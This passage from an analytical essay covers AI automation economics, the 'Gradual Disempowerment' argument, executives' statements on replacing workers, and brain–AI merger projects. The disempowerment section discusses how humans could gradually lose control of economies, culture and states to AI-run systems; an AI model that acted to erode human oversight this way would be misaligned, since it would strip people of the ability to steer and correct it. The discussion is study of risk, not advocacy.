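where s is the saving per job, ℓ is the demand lost per job and N is the number of firms. A monopolist in the example would bear the whole $30,000 loss and would keep the worker. With two firms, each would bear only $15,000 and both would cut the job. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage it does.

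When each further task is harder to automate, firms stop before replacing everyone, but they still automate more than is good for them as a group. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the firms' market. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. More productive AI widens the gap, because every firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, and their efforts cancel out.

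The firms can't solve this by promising to hold back, because each would gain by breaking the promise. A tax on profits doesn't help, because it takes the same share of profit whichever choice a firm makes. A universal basic income doesn't help either, because it raises everyone's spending but doesn't change the $17,000 advantage of cutting the job. Giving workers shares in the firms, or retraining them, reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. A tax on each automated job equal to the harm done to other firms, $27,000 in the example, would work in this model. Cutting a job would then cost the firm $10,000 overall, so all ten would keep their workers.

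The result depends on displaced workers staying poorer. If they move to better-paid jobs, their spending rises, other firms benefit, and competition produces too little automation instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but point to evidence that displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses. Wage insurance and other transfers to people who lose their jobs also shrink the problem because they directly replace the missing spending.

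Lower prices are a bigger problem for the claim that everyone loses. In the basic model, the firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, and the price falls until customers buy it all. The lost $30,000 is a loss of money income, but people who still have jobs can buy more with their pay. The two economists concede that when AI also raises output, their measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

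The model also leaves out where some of the money goes. If a firm saves $20,000 by replacing a worker who earned $60,000, it must be paying its AI supplier the other $40,000, and the supplier spends much of that on chips, electricity and staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single market understates the problem, because layoffs reduce spending in other industries too. That is true, but the suppliers' spending also reaches other industries. The effect on the whole economy depends on whether the people who receive the money spend it as readily as the workers who lost it.

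Fornaro and Wolf study a whole economy and find a similar trap, in which income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who save more. They show that a central bank could turn the resulting slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. Firms would invest more at first, and workers' consumption would rise later. But the policy could raise inflation in the early years, and the central bank might eventually cut rates to zero, after which it could cut no further. They also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Brault and colleagues add that a central bank cannot direct its help to the industries where AI is displacing people.

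The trap could therefore exist and good policy could still prevent most of the damage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is already under way. They would look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that is hard to explain with ordinary models of cost-cutting technology.

Each board in the example intends to cut its own worker's job to get the $20,000. None intends the fall in demand, and all ten would be relieved if something stopped them. Deliberate decisions could therefore lead to very extensive replacement, even if the people making them would rather it did not happen.

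### Losing influence without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to human control over society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. If AI takes over that work and thought, one reason these systems serve people disappears, and people also lose much of their power to steer them.

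Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI decide faster. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to do, which would increase the need for AI.

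Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome that might not look like a crisis, in which people are richer than today but have a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. In their harsher outcome, competition from AI-run activities raises the prices of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

In the layoff trap, firms suffer when workers can no longer afford their products. But if AI systems and the companies that run them became the main customers, firms could keep making money with few human buyers. They would then lose one selfish reason to keep people in work.

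The cultural argument is about the ideas and practices that spread through a society. Harmful ones have always depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI could produce and spread ideas without that limit. It could also identify much faster which messages exploit human weaknesses, before people had time to learn to resist them.

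States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the government. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' consent. Such a state could keep holding elections while votes mattered less and less. AI surveillance and automated weapons could make protest ineffective.

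Using the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state for their living while the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies with growing profits could also spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps the means to survive. They don't think this would require a deliberate scheme or a seizure of power by AI systems.

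*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, all of which need a fairly stable society. If disempowerment caused mass poverty or political breakdown early on, it might interrupt the AI progress that was driving it. This is a serious problem for scenarios that end in economic collapse, but less of a problem for the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which growth continues and most people see little reason to object.

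The claim that firms that resist AI will lose out is also weaker where a company has few competitors or a founder nobody can dismiss. Even in the layoff-trap model, a monopolist has no reason to automate more than is in its own interest.

Explaining everything by incentives is also open to a moral objection, because it can excuse people who helped create those incentives. If a company lobbies successfully against a rule on AI and then says competition forces it to do what the rule would have prevented, it helped create the pressure it cites. Kulveit and colleagues' own account gives this objection some support, since they say that AI companies already have reason to oppose some forms of regulation for the sake of future profits, and that firms which gain from replacing people will use their wealth to shape policy.

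Incentives may explain the company's lobbying too, but that doesn't show that the company had no choice.

We can judge the excuse partly by how a company reacts to a rule that would bind all its competitors equally. In the ten-firm example, a tax of $27,000 per automated job would leave every firm $10,000 better off than if they all cut the job. A chief executive who sincerely regrets being trapped should want such a tax, or at least some common limit. Opposing it would cast doubt on the regret but not disprove it, because the executive might think the tax badly designed or fear that foreign competitors would escape it, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn they could.

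### What profit does not predict

Profit explains why firms would replace people where machines are cheaper, and why they might continue even when doing so harmed every firm. It doesn't explain why a firm would pay more for a machine than for the staff it replaces with no prospect of earning the money back, refuse to rehire people once they became cheaper, or choose to replace people when using machines to help them would be just as profitable.

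Ordinary incentives can also explain efforts to merge humans with AI. A firm that sells brain implants to paralysed patients has customers, and one that hopes to sell them to healthy people may be betting on a future market. Commercial incentives explain much less about why an investor would keep funding such devices after losing all hope that anyone will buy them.

Profit-seeking can also lead people to risk human extinction without wanting it. A company that builds a dangerous AI system before its rivals would keep much of the reward if things went well, while everyone on Earth would share the harm if they didn't. The ten firms face a milder version of the same problem, since each keeps its own saving and passes most of the damage to others. But shareholders gain nothing from extinction itself, which would kill them and every human customer. An executive who thinks it would be good for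 machines to replace humanity must have a reason other than profit. Saying so in public could still be good for business, for instance if it helped recruit talented engineers who agree.

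## What executives and founders say about replacing human work

An executive who says AI will end office work may be stating an aim, making a forecast, giving a warning or selling a product. Only an aim commits the speaker to trying to bring it about. People who give a warning think the result would be bad, so it is fair to ask what they are doing to prevent it. A sales pitch commits the seller to little more than claiming that the product works.

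In late 2024 the start-up Artisan, which sells software that finds potential customers and writes to them, put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The slogan was almost entirely a sales pitch. Artisan's chief executive later admitted that he had wanted to provoke people, and the company kept hiring humans. Most remarks are harder to classify as either sales pitches or sincere aims, because a speaker can sincerely hold an aim that also helps sell a product.

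### A start-up that wants full automation

The plainest statement of an aim comes from Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil launched in April 2025. All three had worked at Epoch AI, an institute that measures the abilities of AI models. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) said the company's products would "enable the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes the goal as "full automation of all work". In June Besiroglu told The New York Times that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Tech Newsday repeated the remark in *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

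Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories. A laboratory gives a model a task in one of these workplaces, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the result. The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The company started with software engineering because code is relatively easy to grade.

The founders sized their market by total wages. They wrote that American workers make about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. These figures amount to a total addressable market, a company's estimate of the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, but they are high even for that because employers automate to pay less. If AI did all American work for a third of the wage bill, as in the insurer's case, $18 trillion in wages would become $6 trillion in sales, and competition among suppliers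 would probably lower that further.

Barnett and colleagues gave the figures for total wages in an announcement where they also forecast what would follow from "completely automating labor", so they almost certainly meant replacing workers rather than selling them tools. The figures alone would not show this, because a company that sold tools to workers could also cite total wages if it hoped to charge for a share of the extra output.

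The investors they named were former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. The New York Times also listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as a backer. Investing did not commit any of them to the goal, since someone could buy a stake because they expected AI laboratories to pay well for training environments, without wanting every job to end.

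The founders want full automation because they think it would make people rich. They expect explosive growth, "vast abundance" and goods nobody can yet imagine. They therefore intend automation as a means to abundance, and presumably to their own fortune, whichever matters more to them. Barnett told The New York Times that greater wealth for society as a whole "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". He treats the job losses as a downside, although a plan to automate the whole economy can hardly succeed without them.

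Besiroglu has been more reassuring about pay, but less consistent. According to Dyos, he said wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". That could be true when machines do half of all work, but full automation would leave no such roles. He added that people also receive rents, dividends and welfare. However, rents and dividends go mainly to people who already own substantial assets, and welfare depends on governments being willing and able to tax whoever owns the machines.

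Kevin Roose, the Times columnist who interviewed the founders, called their pitch "strangely devoid of empathy" for the people whose jobs they wanted to replace. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, he also complained that the founders had no new policy proposals for helping those people, and doubted that their training method would work in jobs where success is hard to measure. The founders thought full automation would take 10 to 30 years.

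On Bratman's account, people who intend a result try to work out how to achieve it. Mechanize's founders had worked out in some detail how to train machines to do jobs, but apparently not how the gains would reach people who no longer earned wages. They therefore seem to expect and hope for general prosperity more than they plan for it. They could reply that distributing the gains is a matter for governments.

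### The argument that it is coming anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that somebody will automate all work whether or not they do. Each invention depends on earlier ones, they say, and usually appears soon after it becomes possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 on different continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions, such as the irrigated farms, street grids and professional army that Cortés found in Mexico.

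The founders accept that societies sometimes refuse a technology, but think this is easy only when a substitute works nearly as well. The United States could do without much nuclear power because it had coal and gas, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was comparable. The world has not cloned people, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They argue that AI would give an advantage quickly, so a country that refused it would fall behind.

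They also think that tools which only assist people will eventually lose to tools that replace them. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They therefore call the decision between assisting and replacing workers "a false choice". In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to build it.

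Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that the world would have had a telephone without Bell. It is much weaker evidence about how fast a society must adopt an invention, or on what terms, and the founders concede that rules can delay adoption. Delay matters a lot to the people affected. The founders' own range for full automation includes both ten and 30 years. A 45-year-old accountant who plans to retire at 65 would finish her career if it takes 30 years, but could lose the last ten years of it if it takes ten.

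Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can advance some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the founders' determinism "completely denies agency" and ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. The most telling criticism comes from Keller, who is more sympathetic to the idea that technology shapes society. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller points out that the founders argue at length that full automation is inevitable but give about a paragraph and a half, without evidence, to the claim that it would be good, which is the only one of the two claims that could justify hurrying.

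If the founders believe their own argument, they are trying to make full automation happen sooner, since they think it would happen without them. Their choice of design can't show whether profit is their real motive, because they expect AI that replaces people to outsell AI that assists people. A firm that shared this forecast and cared only about money would choose the same design.

### Mechanize in 2026

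In 2026, Mechanize still aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy", although its business was much narrower. It stated this goal to recruits in *Junior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from February. In April it announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot.

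*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and obtain a non-exclusive license to its technology. Mechanize's website still gave automating valuable work across the economy as its long-term goal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

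Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive.

Google had an ordinary commercial reason to pay for the deal, because its coding agents lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize had about 35 employees and was never a powerful economic actor. The deal brought a founder who wants full automation into Google, which is a powerful actor, but as an employee with no control over the company's aims.

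### Warnings and forecasts from larger companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He meant this as a warning, and said that the companies making the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming. People who repeat his claim often overstate it. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026), for example, applies the 50 per cent to white-collar jobs in general, a far larger group.

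Anthropic is one of the companies building what he warned about. To limit the harm, he suggested in the same interview that about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of an AI model might go to the government for redistribution, and he acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest. An executive who regrets being trapped by competition should want a tax on every developer, but he loses nothing by suggesting one until a legislature takes it up, so the suggestion is only modest evidence of sincerity.

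Elon Musk mostly forecasts the replacement of human work rather than stating it as an aim. In October 2025 he wrote on X that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", and in November he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be "optional" within 10 to 20 years, like playing sport. Tesla, which he runs, is developing a humanoid robot, so the forecast also promotes its product. He came closer to stating an aim in August 2025, when he announced Macrohard, an xAI project to simulate a software company entirely with AI, which would replace labour, though only in one industry.

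Calling work "optional" doesn't explain where people's income would come from. Unlike people with plenty of money, those whose skills no employer will pay for can't choose whether to work, and they may still have rent to pay. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, reports that Musk's answer is a "universal high income". Without that or something like it, his forecast describes mass unemployment.

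Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long predicted both that jobs will disappear and that people will find new ones. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he expected the price of many kinds of labour to "fall toward zero". In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but that people had always been good at finding new things to do. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) quotes him predicting that whole categories of job would be "totally, totally gone". These predictions don't show that he wants the jobs to go, although OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

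### Executives who say they build tools for people

In his column on Mechanize, which The Star reprinted as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), Roose jokes that most technology executives once "had the decency to lie about it". They told him they were augmenting workers and freeing them from drudgery. Roose assumes they privately expected to replace people. Some may have, but others could have been telling the truth, since a promise to augment workers is only about their tasks, not whole jobs.

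Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, wrote in December 2025 that people should think of AI as a "scaffolding for human potential" and not a substitute. He had said on an investor's podcast that autumn that Microsoft's headcount would grow again, but that each new employee would accomplish much more with AI. The two statements are consistent, but in neither did he say how many people Microsoft's customers will need, which is for those customers to decide.

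Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for advanced AI, told an investors' conference in May 2025, "You're not going to lose your job to an AI". He said the danger was losing it to somebody who uses AI. This describes augmentation, which can also eliminate jobs. Nvidia sells chips whether AI augments workers or replaces them, so Huang has no strong commercial reason to prefer tools that keep people employed.

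Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has explicitly rejected the goal Mechanize describes. In an open letter in July 2025, he said he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". He contrasted this with others in the industry who would direct the technology towards "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity living on handouts. That aim does not rule out job cuts at Meta, because a company can give individuals AI and still decide it needs fewer employees.

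Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is the hardest of the four to classify. In January 2024, before he joined Microsoft, he said at Davos that AI systems left entirely to the market were "fundamentally labor replacing tools". In November 2025 he promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people. Three months later he predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. He may think that markets will replace workers and that companies and governments should resist this. But if his forecast is right, they have very little time to do so, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling the software used for this automation.

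### The change of tone in 2026

In late May 2026 Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. In June he said that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most were also hiring most, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*.

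Amodei had also begun to stress the better possibilities. He said in May that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people's remaining 10 per cent expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) also counts the investors Marc Andreessen, Chamath Palihapitiya and Mark Pincus among the optimists. Pincus has money in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI leaders are shifting how they talk about AI's job impact* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that Suleyman clarified one of his remarks after it went viral.

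Amodei's arithmetic works only if demand grows enough. If the insurer's claims staff became ten times as productive, they could process 60 million claims a year, but the insurer would still have only 6 million, which 100 people could handle. Customers might plausibly want ten times as much software if it were cheaper, but cheaper claims processing won't make the events people claim for, such as burst pipes, ten times as common.

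The executives say they learned from the evidence, and some of it supports them. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. But the Lab had published much the same finding in October 2025, more than seven months before Altman's admission, and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had been making the optimistic case since at least late 2025. Altman also said he had let AI answer his messages and then gone back to writing them himself. His experience suggests that AI may not soon take over a chief executive's correspondence, but it is weak evidence that call-centre agents will keep their jobs.

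New evidence explains even less of Amodei's change. His warning covered one to five years from May 2025, so a quiet first year could not refute it. The argument about the last 10 per cent was not new either. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that human programmers would become more productive as long as AI could not do some small parts of the work, but that AI would eventually take over those parts too. In 2026 he put more emphasis on the productivity gains, but The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) reports that he wrote in a June essay that "enduring job loss" remained possible.

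The Journal asks whether companies were trying to win back public support as opinion soured, and Tech Brew raises the possibility that they were doing damage control. Wilkins argues more bluntly that billionaires moderated their language because they were frightened. The timing is consistent with that explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and that some people on social media had cheered. Fear of the public could also affect executives at many companies at once, whatever their finances.

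Upcoming share sales are a weaker explanation. Rogelberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, at valuations of around $1 trillion each. But a share sale does not obviously give anyone a reason to play down job losses, since buyers of AI shares may like to hear that the product can replace a large part of the world's wage bill. It might still encourage caution, because it attracts attention from politicians, journalists and small investors who are also employees. It cannot directly explain Suleyman's position, because Microsoft went public in 1986, although Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

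Public anger probably explains most of the change in tone, and forecasts that did not come true explain part of what Altman said. Executives could have changed their tone for these reasons without changing their view of where the technology is heading. Altman told the bank that the danger might still be real. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* (2026) cites an OpenAI policy paper from earlier that year that proposed taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week. OpenAI would have had no need to propose these if it had expected little disruption.

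Altman's delight is better evidence of his aims than his revised forecast is. A chief executive who is sincerely pleased that fewer people lost their jobs was not aiming at job losses, just as Bratman's bomber of the munitions plant was not aiming at civilian deaths. But almost any executive would claim to be pleased in front of a bank's customers, whether or not it was true.

### Whether it is all marketing

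The Algorithmic Bridge argues that Mechanize's message was aimed at potential investors, and that its founders made it aggressive because attention is valuable. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast on corporate communication, told Axios that executives' talk about AI was "part fundraising", with perhaps some ego. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggested that an executive who predicts AI will be everywhere is trying to get listeners to behave in ways that make the prediction come true.

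Employers have their own reasons to exaggerate how much human work AI is replacing. Altman complained about "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he added that some of the displacement was real (Rogelberg, 2026). His complaint went slightly against his own interest, because such announcements advertise AI developers' products.

The usual reply is that talk of replacing people is bad marketing, since it invites regulation and hatred. When Mechanize launched, the head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls executives' warnings of mass job loss "extremely destructive" and says they are making high-school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). The attack on Altman's home is weaker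 evidence for this reply, because the suspect's manifesto was about human extinction.

The examples of Microsoft and Nvidia strengthen the reply. Both have sold AI on an enormous scale while their leaders mostly talked about helping workers, so a company can win customers without threatening jobs. Anthropic sells to large employers and needs the goodwill of regulators, so it had more to lose from Amodei's warning than a new start-up would have.

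This reply is weaker for start-ups. Few people have heard of them, so they can benefit from the attention that anger brings, and Artisan provoked anger deliberately. Mechanize does not seem to have depended heavily on persuading outsiders. Its customers are a few AI laboratories that can test its products for themselves, and it sold investors less than 2 per cent of the company for the $9.1 million it raised in 2026. But a dramatic goal could still have helped it recruit engineers and reach the valuation implied by that sale.

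A marketing statement may still be sincere. The Algorithmic Bridge says it does not doubt the founders' intentions, only how free they will be to act on them once they depend on investors' money. A salesperson who believes in the product uses the same words as one who doesn't, so we can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker is sincere.

### What different audiences hear

Mechanize has stated the same goal to investors, journalists, job applicants and visitors to its website. It therefore does well on the audience test, but this consistency is weaker evidence of its intentions because all of the statements were public, and companies usually repeat what they have said in public.

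Altman has been more consistent than the headlines about his reversal suggest. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would entirely automate away some jobs and create new, much better ones. In July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would vanish. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he told infrastructure investors that the traditional balance between labour and capital was shifting drastically. Less than three months later, he said he was delighted to be wrong.

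The investors heard about a shift in power, while the bank's audience heard about the jobs that had survived. Both accounts could be true because, as in Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power, workers can keep their jobs while the owners of machines take a growing share of income.

Musk's message has also varied little. In 2023 he told the British prime minister that a time would come when nobody needed a job. In 2024 he told a technology fair in Paris that probably none of us would have one, and in 2025 he told the investment forum that work would be optional. This consistency makes it likely that he believes the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he wants it to come true.

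Zuckerberg changed his emphasis more sharply. Six months after promising in an open letter to empower individuals, he told investors on Meta's January 2026 earnings call that one very talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams. Investors could take that to mean lower wage costs. The talented person is more powerful than before, but Zuckerberg did not say what would happen to the rest of the team.

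Executives sometimes tell employees directly that they expect AI to cut jobs. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that the company expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce over the next few years. He also encouraged them to learn to use AI. Amazon published the memo on its website, where investors could also read it.

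## Plans to join human brains to AI: statements and funding

Founders who are careful when they talk about jobs have been much more open about wanting to join human minds to machines. Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs to work on joining the two, and Elon Musk has said for years that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, should eventually give people "symbiosis" with AI. So far, Neuralink's implants help paralysed people use computers.

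### What Altman means by merging

In his short 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman reported that most people in Silicon Valley who guessed when humans and machines would merge chose a year between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already started, writing that phones controlled what people did, while social media feeds determined how they felt and search engines determined what they thought. In June 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

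Altman's definition of merging is very loose, covering both plugging electrodes into the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. Billions of people have already merged if using a phone counts, but if merging requires electrodes that let a person control a computer, Neuralink had connected a little over 30 people by November 2026. Nobody has uploaded a brain to the cloud, which Altman called "the full-on-crazy version" in 2016. He said he would love that, as the philosopher Émile Torres recalls in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026).

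Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot is not a true merge, which seems right, since two close friends are still two separate people. Altman's claim that the merge has begun is partly a complaint, and he doesn't seem to want everything his definition covers. He wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to fight it.

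He hopes for a later stage, which he called "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that if humans and superintelligent machines both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team whose members all care about each other. In the alternative he described, humans would start digital intelligence off and then fade away. He therefore favours merging so that people are not superseded.

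Hudson (2017), in a reply to the essay, pointed out that this assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. A wire between a brain and an AI system carries information, but doesn't give the AI any reason to care about the person. It also isn't clear that the human would stay useful. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

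### Musk's argument about speed

R&D World describes Musk as wanting "high-bandwidth" symbiosis so that people can keep pace with AI. Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry each second. Musk argues that people take in a lot through their eyes but can only send information out through speech or a few fingers. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 that, for a computer, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He said a person's output averages less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens, the fragments of words that language models handle.

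That average is so low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep or not communicating. Someone who types 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected many estimates of how fast people process information. They found that people do all sorts of tasks at roughly ten bits a second, although their senses gather around a billion. They concluded that the speed of thought limits this rate, rather than the speed of the fingers. They predicted that Musk would still communicate at about ten bits a second with an implant, and suggested that a telephone would serve him just as well.

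If they are right, a faster connection would do little for a healthy person's output. But their figures cover only what people do deliberately, so an implant might still pick up things that are hard to put into words, such as a mental picture. Musk's argument has another gap, because keeping pace with AI takes more than fast communication. A better link could let someone approve an AI's plan sooner, but it wouldn't help them understand a plan that was beyond them.

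### What Neuralink's implant does

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident eight years earlier, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. According to *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh for LIFE magazine, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving, nearby neurons fire, the electrodes pick up their signals, and software uses them to move a cursor.

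Before he got his implant, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. He can now play chess by thinking. Neuralink reported in 2024 that he had reached eight bits a second in a test of clicking on targets, while its own engineers reached about ten with a mouse. The implant is a huge improvement for Arbaugh, but the engineers would have been slower with it than with a mouse.

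Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does. The software works out where he wants the cursor to go. To ask a chatbot something, he still has to enter the question and read the answer on a screen. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

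The third participant in Neuralink's newer speech trial, VOICE, is a man named Terry who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes a company video from September 2026 in which he thinks words and a computer speaks them. The system can speak in the voice a patient had before the illness, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company has not yet published the trial's data in a journal.

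On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface in the United States. Regulators rely mainly on a pivotal trial when deciding whether a company may sell a device. LINK will test whether people with severe paralysis from ALS can control digital devices by thought. *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LINK builds on earlier studies in the United States, Canada and Britain. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part.

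A device that reads part of the motor cortex is a long way from symbiosis. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes, about as many as Neuralink's implant has, capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph has a reason to stress this because it is developing a rival method, but neuroscientists broadly agree that thoughts involve many parts of the brain at once.

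### Molecules and ultrasound

Merge Labs wants to reach far more of the brain without implanting a device in its tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* interviewed all of Merge Labs' co-founders except Altman. Electrodes get a clear signal because they sit next to neurons, but they reach only a few millimetres deep, and scars around them can weaken the signal. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain. Co-founder Sumner Norman says it can still pick out details of 100 microns. The body of a typical neuron is several times smaller.

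Ultrasound normally detects brain activity by measuring blood flow, which increases around active neurons. According to a Nature report summarized in Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, this method is too slow and indirect to read a patient's intentions in real time, and the technology is decades away. Merge Labs hopes to avoid this problem by using proteins that would fuse with neurons and make their activity visible to ultrasound. It may also use sonogenetics, which would let a device send signals into the brain as well as read them. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) describes this technique as controlling cells with focused ultrasound after new genes have made them sensitive to it.

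The proteins are the hardest part. Merge Labs won't say how it would get them into the brain, but Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, concedes that there is "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work will probably take many years.

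The best results so far come from research that predates the company. In 2021 a team that included Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, who also co-founded Merge Labs, used ultrasound to predict which way monkeys were about to move their eyes or reach with an arm. This showed that ultrasound can read simple intentions from blood flow, with a short delay. Freethink's *AI uses sound waves to read the minds of monkeys* quotes Krishna Shenoy, a Stanford neuroscientist outside the team, calling the method a "spectacular" addition to the toolkit. But the team had first removed a piece of each monkey's skull, because bone distorts the sound.

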